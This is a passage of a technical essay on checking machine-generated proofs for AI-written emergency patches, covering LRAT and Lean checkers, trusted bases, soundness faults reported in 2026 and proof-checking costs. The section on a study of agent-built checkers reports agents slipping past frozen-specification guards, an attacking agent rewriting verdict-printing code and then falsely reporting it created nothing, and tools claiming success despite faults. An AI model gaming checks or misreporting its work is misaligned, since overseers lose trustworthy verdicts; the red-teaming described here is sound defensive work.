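Two responses that are each valid can do harm together. Suppose a hospital has two network links, and a template allows a defender to close one link if the other is open. If the generator requests both closures at once, both pass the check because both links are still open, and the hospital then loses its connection. To prevent this, the checker has to treat simultaneous changes as a single response, or the defender has to apply each change before the next one is checked.

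### Reusing a proof after a small change

A patch usually changes a small part of a large program, so if the defender already has a proof for the whole program, most of that proof may still hold. Each routine has a precondition and a postcondition, and proofs about the rest of the program rely only on these. As long as the patched routine still satisfies both, the generator has to prove only that routine's verification condition.

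The buffer patch, for example, returns a new value, −1, when it refuses a message. If the old postcondition allowed −1, the proofs about the rest of the program remain valid. If it required a non-negative result, the patched routine violates it, and another routine may use the −1 as a position in an array. The generator must then either signal a refusal some other way or change the postcondition and repair the proofs that relied on it.

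Old proofs can also fail when the program has not changed. *Developing Formally Proven Code with AI* (Ochem, 2026) describes code for moving data between buffers, written in SPARK, a language for high-integrity software. Ochem had proved the code safe seven years earlier. It was still correct, but a newer version of the prover used different search methods and could no longer complete the proof. Repairing the proof by hand would have taken several days of finding the failing checks, giving the prover more time and adding hints, so Ochem gave the job to an AI agent. Ochem attributes the agent's effectiveness to the old code, which already recorded much of why it was correct.

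A defender can largely avoid this problem by storing the finished proof as well as the hints. The checker can then follow every step of the stored proof without searching for it again, so a change in the prover makes no difference. After a patch, the generator could reuse the unaffected parts of the proof and search only for the rest.

Few organisations have proofs of their existing software to reuse. Projects such as the one by Anthropic and Theorem could change this for widely used libraries, and RBC-Ukraine reports that Anthropic expects reuse to lower the cost of verification substantially. Verification can also slow updates. According to Inc. Russia, Apple is cautious about updating a cryptographic library it has verified because the audits take so long. An AI that repairs proofs quickly would remove part of that delay, but not the time people spend on any review they still want to do.

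### Proving a weaker property

The generator may also finish sooner if it has less to prove, so it can restrict the inputs. Suppose the copy loop is easy to analyse for short messages but not for long ones. The generator can add a test that refuses long messages and prove the property for the rest. If the loop then runs at most 128 times, the prover can write out all 128 rounds and needs no invariant. The certificate becomes longer, though, and customers who legitimately send long messages lose service.

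Another way is to postpone proving some clauses. For a web server, the defender might accept a patch with proofs of memory safety and confinement, then watch the error rate while the generator keeps working on the proof that the patch preserves service. If that proof doesn't arrive within an hour, the patch expires and the fallback takes over.

The defender should decide before the emergency which clauses can be proved later, because the AI might postpone the hardest ones if it could choose. The right order depends on the system. A website can usually tolerate a patch that refuses too many messages for an hour. The main danger of a load cut is disconnecting the wrong customers, so proof of the clause that protects them should never be postponed.

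## What the checker does, what it trusts and how it has been wrong

A generator can safely submit any number of drafts only if the checker is sound. But a checker is a program, and in 2026 several widely used checkers turned out to accept false claims. Some of the faults were in the part that examines proofs, and others were in the code around it.

### Checking a proof by hand

A defender can turn many safety claims into questions about true-or-false variables. For the write in the buffer routine, each bit of *i* and *n* becomes a variable, and the question is whether any values satisfy *i* < *n*, *n* ≤ 128 and *i* ≥ 128 at once. A program called a SAT solver searches for such values. If none exist, it can output a certificate in the LRAT format, and a small checker can confirm the certificate without searching.

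The earlier puzzle with two switches shows how. With *x* for "switch A is on" and *y* for "switch B is on", its premises are four clauses, or lists of alternatives joined by "or":

1. *x* or *y*
2. *x* or not *y*
3. not *x* or *y*
4. not *x* or not *y*

Philipp's two-step refutation looks like this in an LRAT file:

```text
5 1 0 1 2 0
6 0 5 3 4 0
```

Each line starts with the number of a new clause. The clause's alternatives follow, with 1 for *x*, 2 for *y* and a minus sign for "not", and a zero ends them. The numbers between that zero and the final one are hints, which list the earlier clauses to use, in order. The first line adds clause 5, which is just "*x*", with hints 1 and 2. The second adds clause 6, which has no alternatives and so can never be true.

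To check a line, the program assumes every alternative in the new clause is false, then goes through the hints. Each hinted clause except the last must have exactly one alternative left, which must then be true, and the last clause must have none left.

| New clause | Hint | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| 5, supposing *x* is false | 1: *x* or *y* | *y* is true |
| | 2: *x* or not *y* | Both alternatives are false, a contradiction |
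| 6, with nothing to suppose | 5: *x* | *x* is true |
| | 3: not *x* or *y* | *y* is true |
| | 4: not *x* or not *y* | Both alternatives are false, a contradiction |

This method is sound for a simple reason. Suppose some setting of the switches made all the earlier clauses true and the new one false. Everything the program works out would then be correct for that setting, but it ends with an earlier clause being false, which is impossible. So any setting that satisfies the earlier clauses also satisfies the new one. No setting satisfies clause 6, so none satisfies the four premises. (The full format also allows steps that rule out some solutions, as long as they never rule out the last one.)

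If the generator had given the hints 3 and 2 for clause 5, the checker would have rejected the line, even though the clause follows from the premises. When *x* is false, clause 3 is already true, so it does not force a value for *y*. The checker does not look for better hints. An older format, DRAT, leaves the hints out, so its checkers have to search for the right clauses.

### Checking a proof as a type

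LRAT deals only with true-or-false variables. Claims about messages of any length, or about every possible configuration of a firewall, usually need a richer logic, which proof assistants such as Lean and Rocq provide. Their trusted core, the kernel, treats a statement as a type and a proof as an expression of that type.

Programmers use types such as "whole number" or "text" so that a compiler can reject an attempt to divide a name by three. In a kernel, "*A* implies *B*" is the type of functions that take a proof of *A* and return a proof of *B*. Suppose that *p* is a proof that *A* implies *B*, and *q* is a proof that *B* implies *C*. The following function then proves that *A* implies *C*:

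*a* ↦ *q*(*p*(*a*)), where *a* is any proof of *A*

The kernel checks *q*(*p*(*a*)) from the inside out. *p* takes a proof of *A* and returns a proof of *B*, so *p*(*a*) is a proof of *B*. *q* takes a proof of *B* and returns a proof of *C*, so *q*(*p*(*a*)) is a proof of *C*. If the generator had written *p*(*q*(*a*)), the kernel would have rejected it, because *q* needs a proof of *B* and *a* is a proof of *A*.

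Similarly, a proof that a routine is safe for every message length *n* is a function that takes a number and returns a proof for that length. The kernel also has to calculate, for example to check that a buffer of 64 + 64 bytes has the same type as one of 128 bytes.

Faults in the automatic tools that help write a Lean proof do no harm, because the kernel checks the finished expression. The kernel is more complicated than this outline. Carneiro's *Lean4Lean* states the core of Lean's logic in 13 rules, but the kernel also has to support data types that users define. Nobody reported a soundness fault in the kernel of Lean 3, the previous version. For Lean 4, the developers added features such as fast arithmetic on large numbers, and Carneiro writes that "some soundness bugs crept in".

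### Everything an acceptance depends on

When the checker accepts the buffer patch, the patch is safe only if every layer of the trusted base works correctly. From the bottom up, the layers are:

| Layer | A fault that could let a bad patch through |
|---|---|
| Hardware and operating system | A memory error turns a rejection into an acceptance |
| Compiler and runtime | The compiled checker skips a test that is in its source code |
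| Parser | The patch contains the limit 182, but the parser reads 128 |
| Translation from program to formula | The translation omits the condition for memory reads |
| Logic, and the kernel that applies it | A rule of arithmetic ignores that numbers wrap round |
| Policy | Nobody wrote a clause about reads |
| Code that prints the verdict | The code prints "accepted" after a rejection |

The certificate parser needs less trust than the patch and policy parsers. If the checker misreads a certificate, a step will probably fail. If every step still passes, the checker has found a valid proof of the same claim. But if the checker misreads the patch, it may accept a correct proof about a different program.

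Philipp found a case of this in Sundance, a new solver that produces proofs. Sundance ignored commands that withdraw earlier assumptions, so it solved a different problem from the one in its input file. A checker that had been proved correct accepted the resulting proof, which was valid for the wrong problem. The checker therefore has to read the problem itself and derive the claim from it, as the host does in proof-carrying code.

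### How small a checker can be

In *A Trustworthy Proof Checker* (2003), Appel, Michael and colleagues tried to build the smallest useful checker for proof-carrying code. Their trusted base had fewer than 2,700 lines. Of these, 1,865 define what the proofs are about, and the remaining 800 or so are a C program that checks proofs, then loads and runs the code.

Nearly four-fifths of the 1,865 lines describe the instructions of the Sparc processor, and only 105 define safety itself. Appel and colleagues had to count all 1,865 as trusted, because a wrong definition in the claim leads to a proof of the wrong claim. The definitions inside a proof don't need to be trusted, since the checker tests each one.

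The designers kept the checker small partly by accepting larger proofs. Producers sent each proof as a ready-made data structure, so the checker did not need to parse text. It also had no built-in rules for programming languages or their type systems, only for machine instructions, which made the proofs harder to write. That trade-off makes more sense when an AI writes the proofs, as long as it can find them in time.

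Other systems trust very different amounts of code:

| System | Trusted lines |
|---|---|
| Java virtual machines, measured in 2002 | 50,000 to 200,000 |
| SpecialJ, a proof-carrying-code system for Java | 36,000 |
| Appel and colleagues' checker, 2003 | under 2,700 |
| Philipp's LRAT checker, reference version, 2026 | 350 |
| Philipp's LRAT checker, fast version, 2026 | 710 |
| Philipp's checkers for all formats, 2026 | about 13,500 |

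Philipp's figures look better than they are because they leave out the compilers, the proof assistant and the program verifier that the checkers rely on, and because an LRAT checker doesn't have to include a description of a processor.

Even the 2,700 lines in Appel and colleagues' trusted base may contain a mistake. Early web browsers that ran Java averaged one security-relevant bug per 3,000 lines, according to figures they cite, and at that rate the trusted base would contain about one. The benefit of a small checker is that people can examine all of it, in this case down to the machine code.

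### Faults found in 2026

On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. The conjecture states that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd. The Lean kernel accepted the disproof, and so did a version of nanoda, a separately written checker for Lean proofs.

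The developers' post-mortem, which skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, explains how it passed. The kernel had failed to check the types of some parts of nested data types, such as a tree whose branches form a list of smaller trees. NVD's *CVE-2026-72844 Detail* classes this kind of fault as type confusion. nanoda did check those types, but it omitted an unrelated check on expressions that extract one component of a value.

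On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short example and reported the fault. The developers proposed a fix an hour later, and *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)* (The Lean Language Reference, 2026) announces the corrected version, dated the same day. The developer of nanoda had fixed the other fault a week earlier, after a separate report.

Patrick Hulin found another kernel fault with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, and Lean's developers released a fix on 22 July. The kernel failed to check for undefined variables in one kind of definition. Only a malicious program running in the same process as the kernel could exploit this, and such a program already had simpler ways to get a false proof accepted, according to The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1 (2026-07-22)* (2026).

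The developers then looked for more faults. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0 (2026-08-10)* (2026) lists 12 changes to the kernel and related code. Five fix soundness faults, including the two from July, and a sixth fixes a possible one.

A fault outside the kernel can also lead to a false result. Lean can save time by running compiled code and trusting the answer. In September, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) described a text-handling function whose compiled version gave a different answer from its logical definition for an extreme input. The mismatch was enough to derive a contradiction, from which any statement follows. The company's researchers found the fault while using GPT-5.6 to review code. Listing the false proof's assumptions in Lean would have shown that it relied on compiled code.

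Another fault came to light beneath a verified program. Ten AI agents had written lean-zip, a compression library, and proved among other things that decompressing a compressed file returns the original data. For To Proof Maintenance & Beyond!'s *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, the author had a Claude agent attack the library with more than 105 million automatically generated tests. They exposed no memory faults in the verified code, but two problems elsewhere:

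- **A buffer overflow in Lean's runtime**, the C++ code that every compiled Lean program relies on. When a program requested an enormous block of memory, the size calculation wrapped round and the runtime reserved a tiny one.
- **A crash in the part of lean-zip that opens archives**, which nobody had verified. It took a size from the file and requested that much memory without comparing it with the file's actual size.

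The bug behind the crash resembles the missing test on *len* in the buffer routine. The compression theorem could not have ruled out the crash, because the theorem covers only files compressed by the library itself, and an attacker can write a file by hand.

| Where the fault was | Kind of fault | How fast it was fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Lean kernel (Hulin) | Missing check for undefined variables | In the release of 22 July |
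| Lean kernel (Collatz) | Missing type check on nested data types | Fix proposed one hour after the report |
| nanoda | Missing check on extracted components | A week before the report on the Collatz fault |
| Lean's text functions | Compiled code disagreed with the definition | About three hours for the memory fault, five days for the rest |
| Lean's runtime | Size calculation wrapped round | Fix awaiting approval when the blog post was updated |

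Lean is not unusual in having had soundness faults. Carneiro mentions periodic news of them in Rocq, which checked the proofs about the 123 open-source libraries, and blames the many interacting features of Rocq's kernel. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* notes that people have found such faults in Isabelle and many other proof assistants.

People can now search for such faults more easily. AI helped find four of the five faults in the table, all but the one in nanoda. Joachim Breitner, who reviewed the fix for the Collatz fault, suggested that the two faults were found so close together because models had become able to find them. An attacker can use the same models and keep what they find secret.

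### Checkers built by AI agents

In a study from November 2026, Philipp asked whether AI agents could build trustworthy checkers themselves. Philipp decided what to build and reviewed the specifications. Nobody read the code or the proofs. The agents, which mostly used Claude Opus 5.5, wrote about 45,000 lines of definitions and proofs in Isabelle and 87,000 lines of Rust. For each certificate format, they generally worked as follows:

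1. One group of agents writes a specification in Isabelle and proves that if the checker accepts a certificate, the claim is true. Isabelle then generates a slow reference checker.
2. After a review, the system freezes the specification so that the agents who implement it cannot change it.
3. Other agents write a fast checker in Rust and prove it correct with Verus, a program verifier.
4. A separate agent rebuilds everything and repeats the tests, because an agent's report about its own work does not count as evidence.

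Verus relies on z3, a large solver that has had many soundness faults. The agents therefore extended z3 to produce certificates and used their checkers to examine all 3,726 of its answers about the three fast checkers and 17 example programs. Each answer also passed a checker built without Verus, so the evidence for the checkers is not circular.

The two LRAT checkers agreed on all 14,555 test cases, and neither accepted any of the roughly 3,200 that it should have rejected. The same tests exposed faults in other people's tools. Three existing proof checkers accepted "proofs" that a formula has no solution when it has one, and one of these checkers misread a particular way of writing numbers. Five solvers also gave wrong answers. Philipp reported most of these faults on 18 November. Three days later, some maintainers had released fixes and others had yet to reply.

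Philipp then had an agent plant deliberate defects to see which safeguards would stop them:

| What the defect attempted | Number planted | Passed at first |
|---|---|---|
| An LRAT certificate for a false claim | 5 | 0 |
| A mismatch between program and formula | 39 | 0 |
| A change to a frozen specification | 3 | 2 |
| A hidden assumption that bypasses the verifier | 4 | 2 |
| A test that checks nothing | 7 | 7 |
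| A false verdict from the printing code | 3 | 3 |

All the failures were in the tools around the checkers. For example, the system stopped agents from changing a frozen specification with an editor, but not with ordinary system commands. None of the planted defects passed after repairs, but the repairs targeted those defects, so this is weaker evidence than a test on new defects would be.

The code that prints the verdict was a persistent problem. In an early version, someone could swap two commands so that the checker printed "verified" after every rejection. Verus still accepted the program, because the proof covered how the checker examined the certificate but not how it printed the verdict. Even after the agents extended the proof, an attacking agent altered the printing code so that a setting on the computer could replace the verdict. The same agent wrote in its final report that it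 had created nothing.

Reviewers planted 18 faults in the parser for one type of formula, and the agents' original tests missed 15. Three of the missed faults could have led to a false acceptance. One made the parser read "greater than" as "greater than or equal to", an error that can decide whether a 128-byte buffer overflows. The agents added 101 tests, which caught all 18 faults.

A subtler fault arose from a mismatch between two parsers. One component checked that a formula correctly translated the program, and another checked the proof of the formula. A reviewing agent constructed an input that the two components read as different formulas, and both approved it. The agents' own tool had reported full success throughout. In an emergency system, the checker and the program that installs the patch could similarly read the same patch differently.

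Philipp's theorem guarantees only soundness, so a checker with a hidden trigger that makes it reject every valid certificate would still satisfy the theorem. An attacker who controlled that trigger could force a hospital to use its fallback whenever they liked. Defenders should therefore confirm before an emergency that the checker accepts a good selection of valid responses, and retest it regularly.

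### Which defences help

Isolating the checker takes relatively little effort. A Lean proof can contain programs that run while Lean processes it, so opening one from an untrusted source may let an attacker into the computer. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* treats unreviewed AI-generated proofs as potentially malicious and recommends checking them with a tool named comparator. Comparator processes the proof inside a sandbox and exports the finished expression as plain data, which the kernel then checks outside the sandbox. Three of the five soundness faults in the August release could not get a false proof past comparator. An LRAT certificate carries even less risk of running an attacker's code, because it consists only of numbers.

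Comparator also compares the proved statement with a copy that the user wrote in a trusted place, so the generator cannot substitute an easier theorem. Freezing the policy serves the same purpose in the emergency scheme. In Philipp's case, the agents ran under the same user account as the tools that guarded the specifications, so an agent could in principle have switched those tools off. This suggests keeping the policy on a machine that the generator cannot write to.

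Simple certificate formats help, but they don't guarantee a correct checker. Philipp's specification of LRAT takes 26 lines of Isabelle, compared with 895 for arithmetic on computer numbers, but two of the three faulty checkers that Philipp found were for LRAT. Metamath is simpler than Lean, but one participant in an online discussion posted by RebelPotato reports finding soundness faults in two or so of Metamath's major verifiers, and attributes them to how few people read the code. A simple format also leaves more work to the program that translates the problem into it. For the buffer routine, that program turns *i* < *n* into clauses about individual bits, and somebody has to trust or verify it.

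Proving the checker correct gives stronger evidence than testing it, because a proof covers certificates that nobody thought to test. The work can also expose existing faults. Carneiro is writing and gradually verifying a Lean checker in Lean, and has already found a soundness fault in the official kernel. Even with a proof, users must still trust the checker's compiler, runtime and specification, so the fault in Lean's runtime could affect a verified checker written in Lean.

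A second checker helps most if different people write it from scratch. Carneiro's checker follows the official kernel closely, so it probably shares some of the kernel's faults, according to Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "lean4lean"*. It did share the Collatz fault. nanoda is more independent, and comparator can be set to require that nanoda also accept a proof. A false proof then passes only if both kernels wrongly accept it, according to comparator's documentation on Reservoir.

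However, both checkers can be wrong about the same proof even if their faults are unrelated. A proof can have many parts, and a single proof can exploit a different fault in each checker. In the Collatz case, the part that Lean's kernel failed to inspect was one that the older nanoda wrongly accepted. Because an attacker doesn't choose certificates at random, the checkers' error rates can't simply be multiplied. If each accepts one in 10,000 bad certificates, the pair would accept one in 100 million if the certificates were random and the errors independent.

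A second checker still makes the attack harder, because the attacker needs to know of an unrepaired fault in each at the same time. The Collatz disproof relied on a fault in nanoda that was already gone from the current version when the disproof appeared, so a defender with two checkers has to keep both up to date.

Requiring two approvals also means more rejections of valid proofs. On Lean Kernel Arena's shared tests for Lean checkers, Carneiro's checker rejects all 97 bad proofs but fails to accept 7 of the 150 valid ones. The official kernel gets all of these right, according to Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "official"*. A defender can reduce this problem by running both checkers on the prepared templates beforehand. If the checkers disagree during an attack, the safe course is to reject the response and use the fallback.

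Updating the checker carries a risk, because the new version may contain new faults and people will have had less time to examine it before an emergency. But once a soundness fault is public, any attacker can use it, so the defender should install the fix even during an incident, after confirming that the new version still accepts the prepared templates. The defender can also run the corrected checker on the stored certificates of earlier responses. If a certificate fails, the response may still be safe, but the defender no longer has a proof of that and should replace the response or have someone review it.

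## How the cost of checking grows with the response

Necula and Lee's host checked each packet filter in under three milliseconds, but the longest filter had only 47 instructions. For a patch of thousands of lines, or a change that affects many machines at once, checking time depends on the sizes of the response, its verification condition and its proof. These sizes can differ greatly. The packet filters' proofs were about three times as large as their code, while Claude's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which can be stated in one line, is 13 million lines long.

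Checking time depends mostly on the size of the proof. In the LRAT format, where each step lists the earlier clauses needed to check it, the work is roughly proportional to the length of the file, but it can be greater if many steps refer to the same long clause. If 10,000 steps each refer to the same clause of 10,000 alternatives, a simple checker examines 100 million alternatives, although the file contains far fewer numbers.

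Proofs in a richer logic can take much longer to check. Lean's kernel has to evaluate expressions as it checks a proof, so a hostile generator could write a short expression that takes years to evaluate. The checker therefore needs a time limit. Rejecting every certificate that exceeds the limit may deprive the defender of a good response, but it lets no false claim through.

With well-behaved certificates, then, the main question is how fast proofs grow as responses become more complex.

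### Branches and interacting parts

Suppose a routine reads a message with 20 optional fields, and each field that is present moves the write position `p` forward by 6 bytes:

```text
p := 0
if field 1 is present then p := p + 6
if field 2 is present then p := p + 6
...
if field 20 is present then p := p + 6
buf[p] := 0
```

The position is never more than 120, so the write stays inside the 128-byte buffer. But each of the 20 fields can be present or absent, so there are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 paths through the routine.

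The backward rules of proof-carrying code, applied literally, produce a formula of about that size. Just before the last branch, the formula contains the condition on the write twice, once with *p* + 6 in place of *p* and once unchanged. The number of copies doubles again at each earlier branch, back to the first line.

A more compact method gives each successive value of *p* its own name:

```text
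p0  = 0
p1  = p0 + 6   if field 1 is present,   otherwise p0
p2  = p1 + 6   if field 2 is present,   otherwise p1
...
p20 = p19 + 6  if field 20 is present,  otherwise p19

To prove: 0 ≤ p20 < 128
```

The condition now has one definition per branch, so it grows at the same rate as the program. This technique is called static single assignment, and Verus, the program verifier in Philipp's study, uses it to build its conditions.

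A short formula can have a long proof. A proof that treats each path separately has over a million cases here. A shorter proof first shows that the position after field *k* is between 0 and 6*k*. Each field then needs only two cases, for a total of 40. With 40 fields of 3 bytes each, there would be more than a trillion paths, but the shorter proof would need only 80 cases.

This works because the proof has to carry forward only the range of possible positions. If safety depended on which fields appeared together, the intermediate statements would have to record the combinations and could become very long.

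Interacting parts cause the same kind of growth. Ten devices with four possible states each have 4¹⁰ combined states, which is again 1,048,576, and 20 such devices have more than a trillion. The number of possible orders of events also grows quickly. Two programs of ten steps each can interleave in 184,756 ways, and three in about 5.6 trillion.

The generator can again avoid listing the cases by finding a statement that every step preserves. For a hospital with several network links, the statement might be "at least one link is open". If each of ten devices can take five kinds of step, the proof has to cover 50, however many combined states the devices have. Finding such a statement is the hard part, as it is with loop invariants.

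### True claims that have only long proofs

Some claims have no short proof in a given format. Suppose a defender wants to move 11 services to 10 backup servers, with at most one service on each. This is plainly impossible, but a solver that works only with true-or-false variables can't simply count. It needs 110 variables, one for each pairing of a service with a server. It also needs 11 clauses requiring every service to run somewhere and 550 more forbidding any two services from sharing a server.

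Logicians call these the pigeonhole formulas. In 1985, Armin Haken proved that their shortest refutations in a system called resolution grow exponentially with the number of servers. Resolution has a single rule, which derives "*A* or *B*" from "*A* or *x*" and "*B* or not *x*". The LRAT steps in the example with two switches amount to short chains of resolutions, so Haken's limit also applies to certificates that contain only such steps. An AI can't find a short certificate of this kind by searching more cleverly, because none exists.

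A different proof system, one that uses inequalities, can help. Each pairing of a service with a server counts as 1 if the service runs on that server and 0 otherwise. Each of the 11 services runs on at least one server, so the total is at least 11. Each of the 10 servers runs at most one service, so the total is also at most 10, which is a contradiction. One of Philipp's certificate formats includes steps of this kind.

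Another option is to let a proof define new variables. Stephen Cook showed in 1976 that resolution with such definitions has reasonably short refutations of the pigeonhole formulas, and the full LRAT format allows comparable steps. However, stronger rules make a checker harder to get right. Philipp's LRAT checker can also check simpler proofs in parallel, but must process proofs with the extra steps sequentially.

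No system may be strong enough to avoid long proofs altogether. Cook and Robert Reckhow examined this question in 1979 for formulas with true-or-false variables. It involves two classes of yes-or-no questions:

- **NP** contains questions for which every "yes" answer has short evidence that a computer can check quickly. An example is "Does any setting satisfy this formula?", where the setting itself is the evidence.
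- **coNP** contains questions for which every "no" answer has such evidence. An example is "Is this formula false for every setting?", where a single setting that satisfies the formula proves the answer is no.

Here "short" and "quickly" mean that proof length and checking time are at most some fixed power of the size of the question. Cook and Reckhow proved that a quickly checkable proof system with short proofs of all true formulas exists if and only if NP = coNP. Most researchers believe the two classes differ, though nobody has proved it. If they are right, then in any system that a practical checker could use, some true formulas have only very long proofs.

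There is no computable limit on proof length for claims about numbers or messages of any size, even if NP = coNP. If there were, an algorithm could decide every such claim by trying every proof up to the limit. It could then decide whether any given program is safe, which Rice's theorem shows is impossible.

These results concern the worst cases, and the verification condition for a typical patch may not be one of them. The condition for the buffer patch follows from a few inequalities. Programmers usually have a reason to believe their code is safe, and that reason often leads to a fairly short proof. If a response is hard to prove safe, the generator can also change it. But a defender can't assume that every safe response has a certificate small enough to use.

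### How long real proofs take to check

Philipp measured how long Verus and z3 took to verify a set of programs, and how long it then took to check z3's answers.

| Program | Queries to z3 | Verifying | Checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checker for answer-set proofs | 1,944 | 75.0 s | 544.9 s |
| Checker for z3's proofs | 1,394 | 1,290.9 s | 743.2 s |
| LRAT checker | 195 | 17.7 s | 31.6 s |
| 17 example programs | 193 | 21.1 s | 25.6 s |
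| Total | 3,726 | 1,404.7 s | 1,345.3 s |

(Answer-set programming is a method of solving search problems that people state as logical rules.)

The totals are almost equal, but only because the second program took so long to verify. For the other programs combined, checking took 602 seconds and verifying took 114. Checking a proof can therefore take longer than finding it, although this comparison is biased against checking. The checking time includes two separate checkers for nearly every query and a validation step that recomputes each verification condition and compares it with the query that Verus sent to z3. Philipp ran everything on one laptop that was also doing other work, and treats the times as upper bounds.

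These figures are encouraging for a small patch. The 3,726 queries came from 3,282 functions and averaged 0.36 seconds each. At that rate, checking a patch to five functions would take about two seconds. But the agents had designed the certificate format around these programs, and ordinary server software could be much harder to check.

Solvers can produce very large proofs for a single question. The biggest LRAT file in Philipp's tests was 4.6 gigabytes. On files of at least 10 megabytes, the agents' verified LRAT checker was about as fast as the best unverified one. It was about eight times as fast as cake_lpr, another verified checker, on the files both processed. But cake_lpr's guarantee covers its machine code, while the faster checker relies on an unverified compiler.

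Claude's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is a much larger example. A clean build takes 5 hours and 52 minutes on 96 processor cores with 512 gigabytes of memory, according to Claude's assessment, quoted in Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*. That is a little over 2% of the 11 days that dozens of agents took to write the proof.

Compile time has grown faster than proof length. Claude's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has more than five times as many lines as Mathlib, the community library of Lean mathematics. According to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it in 11 days*, Kevin Buzzard, who leads a separate project to formalise the theorem, found that the proof takes nearly 20 times as long to compile as Mathlib.

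Duplication may explain part of this. In Claude's assessment, about two in five theorem statements in the proof files repeat a statement from another file word for word. More than 300 files each declare the same basic lemma. About 11,700 files also set their own limits on computation, some as high as 2,000 times Lean's default. The agents' task was to complete the proof, and nothing suggests that anyone asked them to make it quick to check. A defender could set a maximum size or checking time in advance and require the generator to shorten any certificate that exceeds it.

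A build also includes work that a defender's checker could avoid. Lean first runs the commands that construct each proof, some of which search, and only then does the kernel check the finished expression. Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "mathlib"* measures the kernel's part alone, for the whole of Mathlib:

| Checker | Time to check Mathlib |
|---|---|
| nano-lean, the fastest | 63 seconds |
| nanoda | 16.0 minutes |
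| Lean's official kernel | 33.7 minutes |
| Carneiro's checker | 40.3 minutes |

All four checkers accepted the same 5.9-gigabyte file, so the choice of checker can matter as much as the size of the proof. But speed isn't evidence of soundness, so a defender who switched to a faster checker would have to examine or test it as carefully as the old one. Even the check of the Fermat proof with nanoda used small patches to speed it up. Anthropic published these patches and reports that they leave the typing rules unchanged.

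### Small witnesses

Before sending a proof, a generator can make it faster to check by adding hints, so that the checker doesn't have to search, and by removing dead ends. Philipp's checkers for z3's proofs start from the final contradiction, follow the hints backwards, and require only the steps they reach to be correct. None of this adds to the trusted base, because a wrong hint or a missing step only causes a rejection. Recording a certificate needn't add much time either. In Philipp's tests, it made the answer-set solver take about 16% longer.

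Proofs can shrink much further if the checker already has suitable rules. Wu, Appel and Stump (2003), in *Foundational Proof Checkers with Small Witnesses*, compare three designs for proof-carrying code. The last column applies their ratios to a patch of 100 kilobytes:

| Design | Proof size relative to the code | For a 100-kilobyte patch |
|---|---|---|
| Necula's compact proofs | About 4 times | 400 KB |
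| Necula's oracle | About one-eighth | 12.5 KB |
| Appel and colleagues' minimal checker | Up to about 1,000 times | 100 MB |

In the oracle design, the checker contains a small search program and rules for constructing a proof. Several rules may apply at a given point, so the generator sends a few bits that identify the right one. If a bit is wrong, the search fails and the checker rejects the code. The one-eighth figure is somewhat too low because it leaves out a separate file that describes the types of the program's procedures.

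The drawback is a larger trusted base, about 26,000 lines by Wu and colleagues' count. An unsound rule could let unsafe code through, and other researchers had found such a rule in the Java system that used this approach. Appel and colleagues' minimal checker avoided that risk, but its proofs were too large to be practical.

Wu and colleagues combined the advantages of both approaches. The generator first sends its rules, each with a proof that the rule is sound. The checker verifies these proofs once and installs the rules, then uses them to examine the program.

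Their introductory example is a tiny language in which a program counts as safe if its result is even:

```text
let x = 4;  let y = x + 8;  x + y
```

The rules include "even plus even is even" and "odd plus odd is even". Once the checker has accepted the proofs of these rules, it can apply them directly to the program: *x* is even and 8 is even, so *y* is even, and therefore *x* + *y* is even. The generator doesn't have to repeat the reasoning about whole numbers for each addition. For machine code, the rules would concern the types of values in the processor and memory.

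Checking time also depends on how the checker looks up earlier results. If it searches a list from one end, a program with 10,000 variables and as many lookups could need about 50 million comparisons. With an indexed table, each lookup takes about the same time however many variables there are, so total lookup time grows in proportion to the program's size. Wu and colleagues achieved this with only 366 more trusted lines than the minimal checker.

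The method suits properties that can be checked with fixed rules, such as type safety. It helps less with a claim specific to one emergency, for instance that a new filter still lets a hospital's messages through, because nobody will have prepared rules for it.

### Checking in parts

A checker can examine each routine of a program separately if the routines have contracts, meaning preconditions and postconditions. Suppose 100 routines run one after another, and each has ten paths. The whole program has 10¹⁰⁰ paths, but separate proofs have to cover only 1,000.

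The contracts have to state every property that the proofs of other routines depend on. If the contract for `process` guarantees only that the result is a whole number, the proof for its caller can't assume the result is non-negative, even if it always is. The checker would then reject a safe program until someone strengthened the contract and proved the stronger version.

The Fermat project used the same approach for theorems. The agents kept statements and proofs in separate files, which made compilation faster, according to Anthropic. Their platform compiled each proof using only the statements it relied on.

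Separate checks can miss a fault in how the parts fit together. If the proof of theorem *A* relies on theorem *B*, and the proof of *B* relies on *A*, each proof passes its own check, but neither theorem has been proved. An agent on the project therefore called the result provisional until the team had rechecked the whole tree and found no circular proofs. Anthropic recounts that the team recompiled all 29,511 theorems the next morning and built them as a single project the day after. In an emergency, the defender has to leave time for this last check.

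Checking each routine separately also saves time after a change. If each of 100 routines takes ten seconds to check, checking the whole program takes 1,000 seconds. If a patch changes one routine but not its contract, the defender can keep the other 99 verdicts and recheck only that routine, which takes ten seconds. If the patch also changes the contract, and 12 other routines call the patched one, the defender must recheck all 13, which takes 130 seconds.

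To reuse a verdict safely, the defender must record which versions of the code, contract, policy and checker it applies to. The program that keeps these records becomes part of the trusted base, because it could let an unsafe combination through if it reuses a stale verdict. A change to shared definitions or tools can also make many verdicts obsolete at once. When the Fermat project moved from Lean 4.30 to 4.33, with the matching version of Mathlib, 26% of its proof files changed and 19% needed individual repair. Defenders would do better to schedule such updates well before they need the proofs.

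A checker can also work on independent parts in parallel. It can test an LRAT step using earlier clauses it hasn't yet confirmed, because if every step passes, all the clauses follow in order. With eight threads, Philipp's LRAT checker took 0.38 times as long as the fastest unverified checker. The two were about equal on one thread, so eight threads made Philipp's checker roughly 2.6 times as fast.

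### Succinct proofs

A succinct proof is a cryptographic proof that a computation was done correctly, which a computer can check in far less time than it would take to repeat the computation. In principle, a generator could run the ordinary checker on a huge certificate and send a succinct proof that the checker accepted it. The defender would then need to check only the succinct proof, which in some systems is the same size however long the computation was.

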